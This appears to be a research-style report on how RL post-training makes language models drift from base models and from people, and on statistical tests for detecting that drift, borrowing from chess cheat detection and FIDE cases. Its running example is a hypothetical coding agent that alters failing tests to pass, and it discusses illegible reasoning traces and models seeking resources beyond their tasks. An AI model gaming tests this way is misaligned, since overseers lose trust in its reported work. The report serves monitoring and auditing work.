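### Separating RL from the rest of post-training

Olmo 3 is one of the few language model families with a checkpoint from every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these checkpoints to find out when models stop giving varied answers. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version was trained on 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RL. The Instruct version had the same kinds of training, but with more varied examples. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RL. The changes below are percentages of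 the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised training | Preference pairs | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, RL reduced diversity much less than training on other models' answers did, but individual tasks could differ greatly from the average. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Instruct version's RL stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity, as training concentrated the model's answers on the dominant correct method.

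Some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes, so losing diversity isn't necessarily drift from human behaviour. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. They had no human answers to compare with, so we can't tell which version of the model was closest to people in its variety.

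*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured the distance from the starting model directly. It found that among the many policies that solve a new task, RL tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original, while supervised training can end up arbitrarily far away. In the failing-test example, suppose that repairing the program or altering the test always earns the reward, and asking a colleague never does. The nearest policy that always succeeds never asks a colleague and keeps the other two actions in their old proportions, which gives 93% repairs and 7% altered tests. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.29. Supervised training on examples that all alter the test would produce a policy that succeeds just as often, but with a KL divergence of 3.0.

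This is because RL learns from the model's own attempts, where common actions appear more often than rare ones. *RL's Razor* also links a smaller KL divergence to less forgetting of earlier abilities, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised training causes more forgetting than RL.

RL's changes are concentrated at a few token positions (a token is a word or part of a word). *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of RL-trained models and their base models at every position in answers the RL-trained models had written. The probabilities were nearly identical at over 83% of positions after one kind of RL with no KL penalty, and at over 98% after a more restrictive kind. A model trained on examples differed from its base at many more positions.

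Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much the few changed positions matter. They applied RL directly to a small Qwen base model, which raised its success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write the answers, but substituted the RL model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, made at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times in an average answer, recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

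The substitutions resemble selective assistance in chess, where a player consults an engine on only a few moves. Averaging over all tokens would dilute the evidence with the 96% of positions where the models agree. A test based on decision points would work better, provided those points include the places where RL changed the policy.

All of these distances are measured from the base model, which is an imperfect imitation of people. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that current models predict the next word of a text much better than human readers do. People read predictable words faster, so a good model of readers should assign low probabilities to the words that slow them down. Up to about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Since then the relationship has reversed, probably because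 models retain far more facts and earlier words than readers can. For example, a model that has memorised Elvis Presley's birthplace assigns a high probability to "Tupelo" where many readers wouldn't expect it.

Newer base models have become better at predicting choices in experiments and worse at predicting reading times. An agent could stay very close to its base model and still behave very differently from people, in ways that depend on which behaviour a tester measures.

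### Outputs that are too typical

On mathematics problems, researchers have mostly found that RL-trained models' outputs are typical by their base models' standards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured how well base models predicted the answers of their RL-trained versions, and found that these answers were as predictable as the most predictable of the base models' own. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that the trained model's answers became steadily more typical of the base model during training, while the trained model became less likely to give the varied answers that the base model had originally given, including the correct ones.

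In a chess-style test with the base model as the reference, such a policy would have a strongly negative surprisal score, like a player who always chooses the most popular move. (The averages can still hide a few surprising tokens, such as some of the 4% of positions that Zhang and colleagues found.)

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2025) proves why this happens in a simplified version of RL with a KL penalty. Correct answers that are already probable tend to be sampled and rewarded more often, and their probabilities also rise more.

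Suppose a base model solves a problem by a common method 10% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and the weight β on the KL penalty is 0.5. If training rewards both methods, the common one rises to 43% and the rare one to 4.3%, so their ratio stays at 10 to 1. But there is an 85% chance that the rare method never appears in 16 attempts. If training then rewards only the common method, the common one rises to 45% and the rare one falls to 0.6%, which makes the ratio 74 to 1.

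The narrowing can spread to problems where the model has never earned a reward. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the different answers two models gave to each training problem during RL, and compared them with those from an equal number of attempts by the same models before RL. On problems they had not yet answered correctly, the models gave fewer different answers during RL than before it. Those problems had provided no reward to learn from, so the narrowing must have come from training on the solved ones. A human reference built for the tasks an agent trained on could therefore miss changes elsewhere.

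RL does not always narrow a model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to unfinished base models and found that it improved success both on a single attempt and in 32 attempts. When supervised training on the same problems came first, RL improved success on a single attempt but not in many attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a small Olmo model through 13 checkpoints of RL. Its success rate on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Success in many attempts is only a rough guide to variety, since a model can find more answers by making fewer mistakes, but these results count against a general rule that RL shrinks what a model can do.

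RL can also make a rare habit common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for encouraging an optional "Nerdy" personality. This reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned such creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

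The habit then spread to answers without the personality, where mentions increased by nearly the same proportion during training. Some of the model's own answers full of goblins also ended up among the examples for later supervised training. A policy can thus become more typical in its reasoning while its choice of words becomes stranger, and an average surprisal could hide both changes.

### Changes in the language of reasoning traces

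The text a model writes before it answers is under less pressure to stay human than the answer itself. When the reward depends only on the final result, RL doesn't penalise odd wording along the way. Zhang and colleagues' model settled into fixed phrases, repeating ordinary words at rates few people would. It began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", and 16 of its answers had only about three different openings, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. It also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

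Models also reason more smoothly than actual learners. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' reasoning with recordings of novices thinking aloud while solving problems. The models' explanations were much longer and more elaborate, with a slightly less varied vocabulary, while the students spoke in fragments and tried things out. This comparison reflects all of the models' training, not RL alone.

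Some reasoning traces have become hard to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that contains the sentence "Ear illusions." between fragments of punctuation and a plan for the final code. The paper also cites an earlier finding that deleting illegible passages makes models' answers considerably worse, so at least some of this text seems to help the model.

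Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence of the model from people, averaged over people's actions. They prove that this divergence has no upper limit under RL that rewards only the answer. Under supervised training the limit is finite, because the model must keep imitating a fixed set of examples. The proof doesn't establish how much drift usually occurs, and it leaves out the KL penalty that many developers use.

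They also prove that any fixed limit on the divergence limits the reward a model can reach. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the best policy under such a reward always gives the same answer, and that alone makes the KL divergence in this direction infinite. Even a model that wrote normal English and never made an arithmetic mistake would have infinite divergence.

In their more informative experiment, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, using either RL or supervised training on worked solutions, with five runs of each. Other models then read part of each reasoning trace, without seeing the question, and predicted its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, these predictions were less accurate on the RL traces than on the supervised ones, even when both versions solved equally many problems. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

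Sullivan and Koller think this is because the task was new to Llama and Gemma, which had solved almost none of the problems before training. The Qwen base model could already solve about 61% but often failed to stop after its answer, so much of what it had to learn from RL was when to stop. If they are right, drift in language comes from learning something the base model couldn't do. This fits *RL's Razor*, since a model that can already solve a problem doesn't have to change much. But the evidence comes from three models and one set of problems, and the readers were post-trained models, not people.

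Separate runs of the same model also drifted in different directions. For both Llama and Gemma, models trained by RL from the same base and on the same problems were worse at following each other's traces than supervised models were. A tester therefore can't rely on the signs of drift found in one trained model to appear in another.

A model can reason in strange ways and still act normally. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a blog post about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quotes Anthropic's review of the models' behaviour during RL. Anthropic found illegible reasoning in a few training environments with long tasks, but "little sign of deceptive or highly surprising actions". A combined surprisal score for such a model would mostly reflect its reasoning text, so a tester should score the reasoning and the actions separately.

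## How many decisions a test needs, and testing continuously

The number of decisions a test needs depends on how far the agent's choices differ from people's and on how much the tester knows about the agent in advance.

### Sample sizes under ideal conditions

Suppose people choose a particular action with probability p and the agent chooses it with probability p + d. Over n independent decisions, the agent's expected surplus is n × d, and chance variation has a standard deviation of √(n × p(1 − p)). The expected surplus reaches a z-score of z when

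n = (z / d)² × p(1 − p)

Human choices would exceed a threshold of z = 4 by chance once in 31,574 samples. With this threshold and p = 0.5, a surplus of 10 percentage points requires (4 / 0.10)² × 0.25 = 400 decisions, and a surplus of 5 points requires 1,600. Samples of these sizes give only an even chance of detection, because about half of them will contain a smaller surplus than expected. An 80% chance requires replacing the 4 in the formula with 4.84, which raises the sample sizes to about 590 and 2,340.

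A likelihood ratio can need far fewer decisions if the tester knows how the agent chooses. On average, each of the agent's decisions raises the logarithm of the odds by the KL divergence of the agent from people. If α is the acceptable error rate, the odds have to grow to 1/α, which takes roughly this many decisions:

n = log(1/α) / KL(agent ‖ people)

For the same error rate of 1 in 31,574, log(1/α) is 10.4. The agents in MindGym had estimated divergences of 0.136 to 0.241 per decision, so they would need about 43 to 76 decisions. These numbers are low mostly because the divergences are large. A 10-point surplus on an even choice, which is a divergence of only 0.02, would take more than 500 decisions by this formula.

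### What the formulas leave out

A range of 43 to 76 decisions is optimistic because nobody knows an agent's probabilities beforehand. If the tester uses a guess instead, the logarithm of the odds grows per decision by only

KL(agent ‖ people) − KL(agent ‖ guess)

The invented coding agent has a divergence of 0.57, so a tester who knew exactly how often it takes each action would need about 18 failing tests. If the tester instead expects the more extreme agent from the same example, which alters the test 80% of the time, the growth in evidence falls to about 0.07 per decision, and the tester needs more than 150 failing tests. With a worse guess, the growth becomes negative, and more data make the agent look more human.

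Errors in the human reference usually have the opposite effect, because they inflate an agent's measured divergence. *CSE702 Week 6A*, a set of Regan's seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, gives an example. Regan fitted his choice model to all 28,176 counted moves of a 2024 tournament in Cambridge, so that the expected number of engine matches equalled the actual 13,387. A test based on the likelihood of the same moves gave a total of 55,595, while the expected total under the model was 53,022. The difference is only 5%, but it produces a z-score of 7.84 for a whole tournament of human players.

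The same 5% excess over 200 moves would give a z-score of about 0.7, which is too small to notice. Some of the model's other errors are much larger. The players captured a piece in 27.6% of the positions where they could, against an expected 22.0%, which gives a z-score of 35. Regan leaves open whether people really like capturing that much or the model's projections are wrong. Either way, an agent that captured as often as people do would fail a test for drift.

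### Decisions in the same task

Both formulas also assume that decisions are independent. In University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 4* (2025), Regan gives a chess example of why they aren't: Viswanathan Anand missed a chance against Magnus Carlsen because he was fixated on advancing a pawn at the edge of the board. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start of a task may likewise make twenty unusual choices for that one reason.

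Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation. If each task contains m decisions and any two of them have a correlation of ρ,

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

With 20 decisions per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Twenty such tasks contain 400 decisions but only as much information as 138 independent ones. A test that needs 400 independent decisions would need 1,160 correlated ones, from 58 tasks. Longer tasks help little, because at this correlation a task of any length provides no more information than 10 independent decisions.

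Regan's correction for chess, which lowers z-scores by 10% to 15%, corresponds to a design effect of only 1.2 to 1.4. The design effect can be much larger for language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages, so each question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one. On another reading test the standard error rose by only 10%, so a tester has to measure the effect for each set of tasks.

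Tokens are an even worse unit than steps. Once an agent starts writing a command, most of the remaining tokens follow from the first few, and a run of many thousands of tokens may contain only nine or ten real decisions. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the unit should be the whole interaction, including tool results and user feedback.

The exception is when the reference gives exactly the right probability for each token given everything before it. The differences between actual and expected surprisal are then uncorrelated, and a tester can simply add up their variances. This can work when the reference is a copy of the model under test. A human reference lacks information about the person's habits and current plan, so its errors persist through a task.

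The practical remedy is to resample whole tasks. The tester draws tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results then reflects any dependence within tasks, so the tester doesn't have to estimate ρ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this automatically.

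Resampling still needs enough tasks. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard corrections, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal curve are unreliable below a few hundred data points, even after a correction for clusters. A threshold of z = 4 is even more demanding, because it depends on the far tail of the curve, which 50 tasks can't check.

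### Checking the results as they arrive

A developer monitoring an agent during training will want to check the score every day rather than wait for a fixed number of tasks. With an ordinary test, repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A z-test with a 5% error rate, checked after each of ten equal batches, raises a false alarm about 19% of the time. If the checks never end, a false alarm is certain, because a z-score that fluctuates at random will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

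*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this problem in systems where one language model judges another's answers. The judge regularly re-scored items from a fixed set that people had already rated, and a monitor tracked the gap between the judge's scores and theirs. Li ran the monitor on streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed. A z-test on the most recent scores, repeated at every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An e-process with a permitted error rate of 10% raised one in about 3%.

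An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The likelihood ratio is an example. If people choose action a with probability p(a), and the tester's guess about the agent gives it q(a), the average factor for a person is

Σ p(a) × q(a) / p(a) = Σ q(a) = 1

This holds for any q that the tester fixes before seeing the action. One can think of each factor as the payoff of a fair bet against the hypothesis. An e-process is the bettor's running total, starting from 1, when every bet stakes all the money won so far. The tester may choose each bet in the light of earlier results, and raises the alarm when the total W reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality, from 1939, guarantees that a true hypothesis leads to an alarm with probability at most α, however often the tester looks. The proof takes two lines:

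1. A fair game stays fair whenever one stops, so if the bettor stops at the alarm, or at decision n if there has been none, the average of W is at most 1.
2. W is at least 1/α whenever there is an alarm, so 1 ≥ (1/α) × P(alarm), and therefore P(alarm) ≤ α.

Since n can be as large as one likes, the guarantee has no time limit.

Here is a possible run for the coding agent. With α at 1%, the alarm comes at 100.

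| Failing test | Agent's action | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repairs the program | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | Alters the test | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 3 | Repairs the program | 0.92 | 5.8 |
| 4 | Repairs the program | 0.92 | 5.3 |
| 5 | Alters the test | 6.8 | 36 |
| 6 | Repairs the program | 0.92 | 33 |
| 7 | Alters the test | 6.8 | 225 |

The tester can stop at the seventh failing test. If the agent had asked a colleague for help at the third, the total would be only 12, because asking has a factor of 0.05. A cautious tester can stake half the money each time, which changes the factors to 0.96 for repairing the program, 0.53 for asking and 3.9 for altering the test. One request for help then removes about half the total instead of 95% of it, but the original seven actions bring the total only to about 50.

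Because the e-process allows stopping at any time, it needs more decisions than a single z-test, over 500 instead of 400 for the 10-point surplus. Its time to detection is predictable. In a chess simulation from Turk and Polson's *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), the median time to detection matched log(1/α) divided by the growth rate.

The guarantee holds even when decisions depend on each other, provided each factor averages at most 1 given everything that has happened so far. A human reference that ignores part of the history may not meet this condition. In that case, the tester can place one bet per task, on a summary of the whole task, so that dependence between decisions within a task doesn't break the guarantee.

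### Tests already built for language models

Most existing tests look for unannounced changes in a model. Li's monitor measures the gap between a judge's scores and human ratings, but its baseline is the judge's initial gap, so a judge that had always disagreed with people would not trigger an alarm. After Li replaced the judge with another version of Gemini, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset when the judge re-scored one of 200 items at every fifth step. It detected the change in only 4 runs when the judge re-scored one of 50 items at every twentieth step.

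Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built an e-process that takes an earlier or certified version of a model as its baseline. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a program scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier answers, turns the scores into a bet with the factor

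(1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) / exp(ε)

If the two versions behave alike, the φ terms cancel on average. The network gradually learns how the versions differ, so the tester doesn't have to guess the difference in advance. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 to remove its safety training and compared the fine-tuned versions with the original. Using up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

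The number ε is a tolerance: smaller differences don't trigger an alarm in the long run. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set it to the difference that new sampling settings alone would cause. A test against people also needs a tolerance, because no agent behaves exactly like a person and no reference is exact. Suppose a tester divides every likelihood ratio by exp(0.1), which covers reference errors that raise the average human factor to no more than about 1.11. The evidence then grows by 0.1 less per decision, and MindGym's 43 to 76 decisions become about 73 to 290. If an agent's divergence is below 0.1, no amount of data will be enough to detect it.

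*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used fixed samples. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers, then tested whether they would seek resources or influence beyond what their tasks needed. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, and the analysis resampled whole questions because different wordings of the same question aren't independent tests.

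To check the false-positive rate, Kaplan compared two samples from the same model in each of 40 cases. The samples differed significantly in 2 cases, as expected at the 5% level. Thirty questions were enough to detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time. For models that gave it 63% to 85% of the time, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points, because the variance, p(1 − p), is larger when the rate of acceptable answers, p, is closer to 50%. Detecting a 5-point shift in those models would take 50 to 140 questions.

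Asking more questions would not have solved a bigger problem, which is that a large sample from one setting can miss a change that a small sample from another would reveal. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, one model's share of acceptable answers fell by 30 points with its reasoning switched off, but by only 1 point, a difference within the noise, when it reasoned before answering.

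Other tests check whether a commercial service really runs the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of the service's answers with samples from the model's published weights, and flagged 11 of 31 services for less than $1 each. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares two services by their probabilities for the first token of an answer. It calculates the error rate by repeatedly shuffling which sample came from which service and counting how often the shuffled samples differ more than the original ones. For an agent, the test would have to shuffle whole tasks rather than single decisions.

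*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, is closer to the surprisal test in chess. It calculates a surprisal z-score for each answer, using the advertised model's weights as the reference, and counts the answers that score above 3. Honest services run the same model with different settings, so a threshold that works for one can raise false alarms on another. The test therefore adjusts for the overall randomness of a service's answers and sets its threshold high enough that each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations passes at least 95% of the time.

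The test then falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting, from 200 requests, a service that secretly used another model for 10% of its answers. Given the same range of honest settings, adapted versions of *Model Equality Testing* and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had no power to detect the main substitute models when they supplied 10% of the answers.

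In one of the 16 combinations, *API-TAIL* itself failed to detect the substitute model, even with 400 requests. The substitute was an older release of the same model, served by its developer. A test that compares agents with people would have the same difficulty, since people differ from one another much as honest services do. A threshold that lets every kind of person pass will also let some agents pass, whatever the sample size.

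In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tested for an effect of RL itself, to see whether an outside auditor could discover that a company had used customers' private documents in RL. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker, asks the model to insert an odd string of characters whenever it sees the marker, and tends to rate answers with the string more highly. If the company trains on these documents and ratings, the model should become more likely to produce the string when the marker is present. The auditor measures how much adding the marker changes the string's log-probability, averaged over many new documents.

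For each of two datasets, the researchers trained 100 policies, half with the documents and half without. The policies trained without the documents are the baseline, so a high score is evidence that a policy was trained on them, not that it behaves unlike a person. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random policy trained on the documents scores higher than a random one trained without them, was 0.756 for the first dataset and 0.762 for the second. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without the documents, the test detected 67% and 60% of those trained with them, although the interval for the 67% runs from 33% to 77%. The documents made up 1% of the training data in these tests, and at 0.1% the signal almost disappeared.

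Chen and colleagues count each trained policy as one observation, however many documents they test it on. Some policies trained on the marked documents showed a strong effect and others showed none, so asking one policy more questions can't replace training more policies. If the scores followed a normal curve, an AUROC of 0.76 would put the two groups about one standard deviation apart. An auditor would then have to average the scores of about 16 independently trained policies to expect a z-score of 4, and an outside auditor usually has access to only one.

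Several of these tests could use people as the baseline if someone collected the data. In Richter and colleagues' test, for example, people's scores on the same tasks could replace the older model's, and the tolerance could be the typical difference between two groups of people. Each person would then be a cluster too, because one person's choices reflect the same habits. By the rule of thumb for clusters, the comparison would need at least 50 people and 50 tasks.

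## False positives

Honest play would produce a z-score of 4 or higher about once in 31,574 samples. The chance that a player with such a score is innocent is a different figure, the share of players scoring this high who are honest. It also depends on how common cheating is, which nobody can learn from one player's moves.

### From a score to a probability of cheating

Bayes' rule connects the two:

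P(cheat | flag) = c × s / (c × s + (1 − c) × f)

Here c is the share of players who cheat, s is the share of cheaters the test flags, and f is the share of honest players it flags. Regan estimates that c is 1 in 10,000, or perhaps nearer 1 in 5,000, for chess played in person and about 1 in 50 for chess played online.

How often a flag at a given z-score is wrong depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that every cheat reaches a z-score of 4. Among 10 million in-person performances, 1,000 would come from cheats and about 317 honest ones would reach 4 by chance, so about 24% of flags would be wrong. Among 10 million online performances, 200,000 would come from cheats and about 310 honest ones would reach 4 by chance, so about 0.2% of flags would be wrong.

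Real tests miss many cheats, which makes each flag less reliable:

| Setting | z of 4, all cheats caught | z of 4, a tenth caught | z of 5, a tenth caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, 1 in 10,000 cheat | 76% | 24% | 97% |
| In person, 1 in 5,000 cheat | 86% | 39% | 98.6% |
| Online, 1 in 50 cheat | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.99% |

If honest players' scores follow the bell curve, a less sensitive test still flags 1 in 31,574 of them but catches fewer cheats, so a larger share of its flags are false. Regan has argued that missed cheats don't matter here, because an honest player is also less likely to score 4 on an insensitive test. That holds only if the test gives honest players lower scores than the curve predicts.

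Other evidence can make a modest score much more convincing. Regan describes a player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, which occurs by chance about once in 2,000 samples. If at most 10 players a year dress like that, an honest one will reach such a score about once in 200 years. But officials who would have found any of ten such odd habits equally suspicious should expect a false positive about once in 20 years. The player's score later rose above 6 with an improved model and more games.

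### Testing many players

The mathematician John Littlewood observed that people notice so many things that each of us should expect a one-in-a-million event about once a month. Regan's *Littlewood's Law* (2013) applies this to chess. At the time there were about 1,000 player performances to test each week, so he expected a z-score of 5 to occur by chance about once in 60 years. FIDE's prize events now produce nearly 100,000 player records a year. If everyone were honest, about 135 records a year would reach a z-score of 3 and three would reach 4, while a 5 would occur about once in 35 years.

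A player rated in the 1400s had a screening index of 75, five standard deviations above the mean, but scored only four points out of nine, which makes extensive engine help unlikely. This may have been a chance result of the kind expected about once in 35 years. It seems more likely that the index produces extreme values more often than the bell curve predicts, because it ignores how forcing each player's positions were.

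Testing only one player doesn't avoid the multiple-testing problem if the suspicion came from the tournament results, because the official has in effect searched the whole field to find that player. In an open tournament with 500 honest players, about ten will have a z-score above 2.05 by chance. The player who attracts suspicion will probably be one of them, because accurate moves win games.

Honest players are likely to produce a rare result over a long career. A professional who plays 150 tournaments over 25 years has a 78% chance of at least one result that honest play produces only once in 100 tournaments.

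### Where FIDE draws the line

In 2013, Regan proposed three uses for a z-score: as a hint to officials during a tournament, as support for physical evidence, and as sufficient evidence by itself. He suggested a threshold of 5, or perhaps 4.75 or 4.5, for the last use.

FIDE adopted a similar scheme in regulations that took effect in November 2024, and its ethics commission was still citing them in July 2026. Under these rules, a z-score of 2.50 or more can support other evidence. A z-score of 5.00 in person or 4.25 online is enough on its own, and the player must then prove their innocence. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on someone playing better than their rating.

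FIDE wants to be 99% to 99.9% sure that a player cheated, which it considers enough to meet the Court of Arbitration for Sport's standard of "comfortable satisfaction". It estimates that the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that a player who reaches the online threshold cheated. This implies that roughly 1% of online players cheat, and Regan's estimate of 2% would nearly double the odds. For in-person games, the threshold is a z-score of 5, which gives only a 97% probability of cheating, below FIDE's target, if 1 in 10,000 players cheat and the test catches a tenth of them. According to Time, as of 2022 FIDE had never punished anyone based on statistics alone.

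### Niemann and Nakamura

In September 2022, Magnus Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, at a tournament in St. Louis and hinted on Twitter that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was 12 and 16 but denied cheating since. A 72-page report by Chess.com concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games.

The organisers asked Regan to test Niemann's recent play, and he found it within the expected range for Niemann's rating. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also told Chess.com's investigators that he believed Niemann had cheated online in 2015, 2017 and 2020. The two findings are compatible because they concern different games. Niemann sued Carlsen and Chess.com for $100 million and cited Regan's analysis, and Chess.com also cited Regan in its own support.

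Niemann's confession changes the base rate. Regan compares it to putting a black mark in the jackets of 10 golfers out of 5,000. Somebody in a large field will eventually hit a hole in one, but it is a real coincidence if one of the marked ten does. If the confession raised the initial probability of cheating in person from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the probability that a player with a z-score of 4 had cheated would be 99.7% instead of 76%. But Niemann's score was ordinary, so the higher base rate had no statistical evidence to strengthen.

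In November 2023, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik suggested that an online blitz streak by Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, was too improbable to be honest. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 games. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, call Kramnik's reasoning an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence.

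They calculated both. Nakamura's rating was about 366 points above his opponents' average, which gives him an 89% chance of winning each game. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

46 × 0.8916^45 × 0.1084 ≈ 0.029

For the base rate, they used a remark by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, that about 1 in 10,000 players cheat online. They also assumed that a cheater would certainly produce such a streak. The odds of innocence are then 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, a probability of 99.65%. With a base rate of 1 in 500, the probability falls to 93.5%.

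The result depends heavily on the base rate. With Regan's online estimate of 1 in 50, the same calculation gives only a 58% chance of innocence. The calculation is also unfair to Nakamura because it considers only these 46 games. He had played more than 3,500 on the site, and he objected that Kramnik had picked the best stretch. Maharaj and colleagues reject this objection by citing the likelihood principle, under which the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. But the data here are all 3,500 games, and Kramnik left most of them out.

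The streak was selected from 3,500 games, which contain 76 separate stretches of 46 games. If the rating gap was similar throughout, an honest Nakamura had about an 89% chance of producing such a streak in at least one of them. The streak is then almost no evidence of cheating, and even if 1 in 50 players cheat, there is still a 98% chance that he is innocent.

FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the ruling that suspended Kramnik, summarises evidence given to FIDE's investigators by several experts, who agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play. One of them, the grandmaster David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks normal too. But the judges held that the experts could not definitively prove Kramnik's method unreliable, because he had not fully disclosed it.

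The judges still found, by two votes to one, that he had made reckless accusations. They wrote that an unvalidated method might justify a private inquiry, but not naming players in public. The chairman dissented, arguing that publishing statistics is not an accusation. According to the ruling, the Czech grandmaster David Navara reported panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a rapid loss of 68 rating points after coming under such suspicion.

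Turk and Polson simulated an honest player with Nakamura's accuracy and uneven style, and their monitor flagged none of 400 runs of 46 games. When n tests produce no flags, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate at 3/n, so the rate could still be as high as 0.75% of runs. The simulated player was also designed without the timing pattern that the monitor looks for, so the result is weak evidence about real players who might show that pattern innocently.

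### A hypothesis that is always false

In chess, many flags are wrong because few players cheat. A language agent, however, never chooses exactly as people do, so a flag that rejects the hypothesis that it does is always correct, but the tester learns nothing new from it.

Suppose people pick one of two harmless options 50% of the time and an agent picks it 51% of the time. Over n independent decisions, the expected z-score is 0.01 × √n / 0.5, which is 0.4 after 400 decisions, 4 after 40,000 and 20 after a million. A second group of people would fail the same test if their rate differed from the first group's by one percentage point. A useful test needs a hypothesis that could be true of some agents, so that those agents can pass.

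One repair is a tolerance like the one in Richter and colleagues' test. In a z-test, the tester subtracts the acceptable surplus, δ:

z = (observed surplus − δ) / standard error

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 40,000 decisions, an agent that picks the option 52% of the time is well within the limit, although an ordinary test would give it a z-score of 8. An agent that picks it 58% of the time gets a z-score of 12 even after subtracting the tolerance. The tolerance also means the tester needs a larger sample, with 1,600 decisions instead of 400 to expect a z-score of 4 from a 10-point surplus.

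The tolerance should depend on the action. If people alter a failing test 5% of the time and an agent does so 10% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.02. An agent that picks a harmless option 60% of the time instead of 50% also has a divergence of about 0.02. Developers will probably care much more about the altered tests, so they should set a stricter limit for such actions.

The other repair is to compare the agent with the same model before RL. The tester measures both versions' distance from people and takes the difference:

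change = KL(after ‖ people) − KL(before ‖ people)

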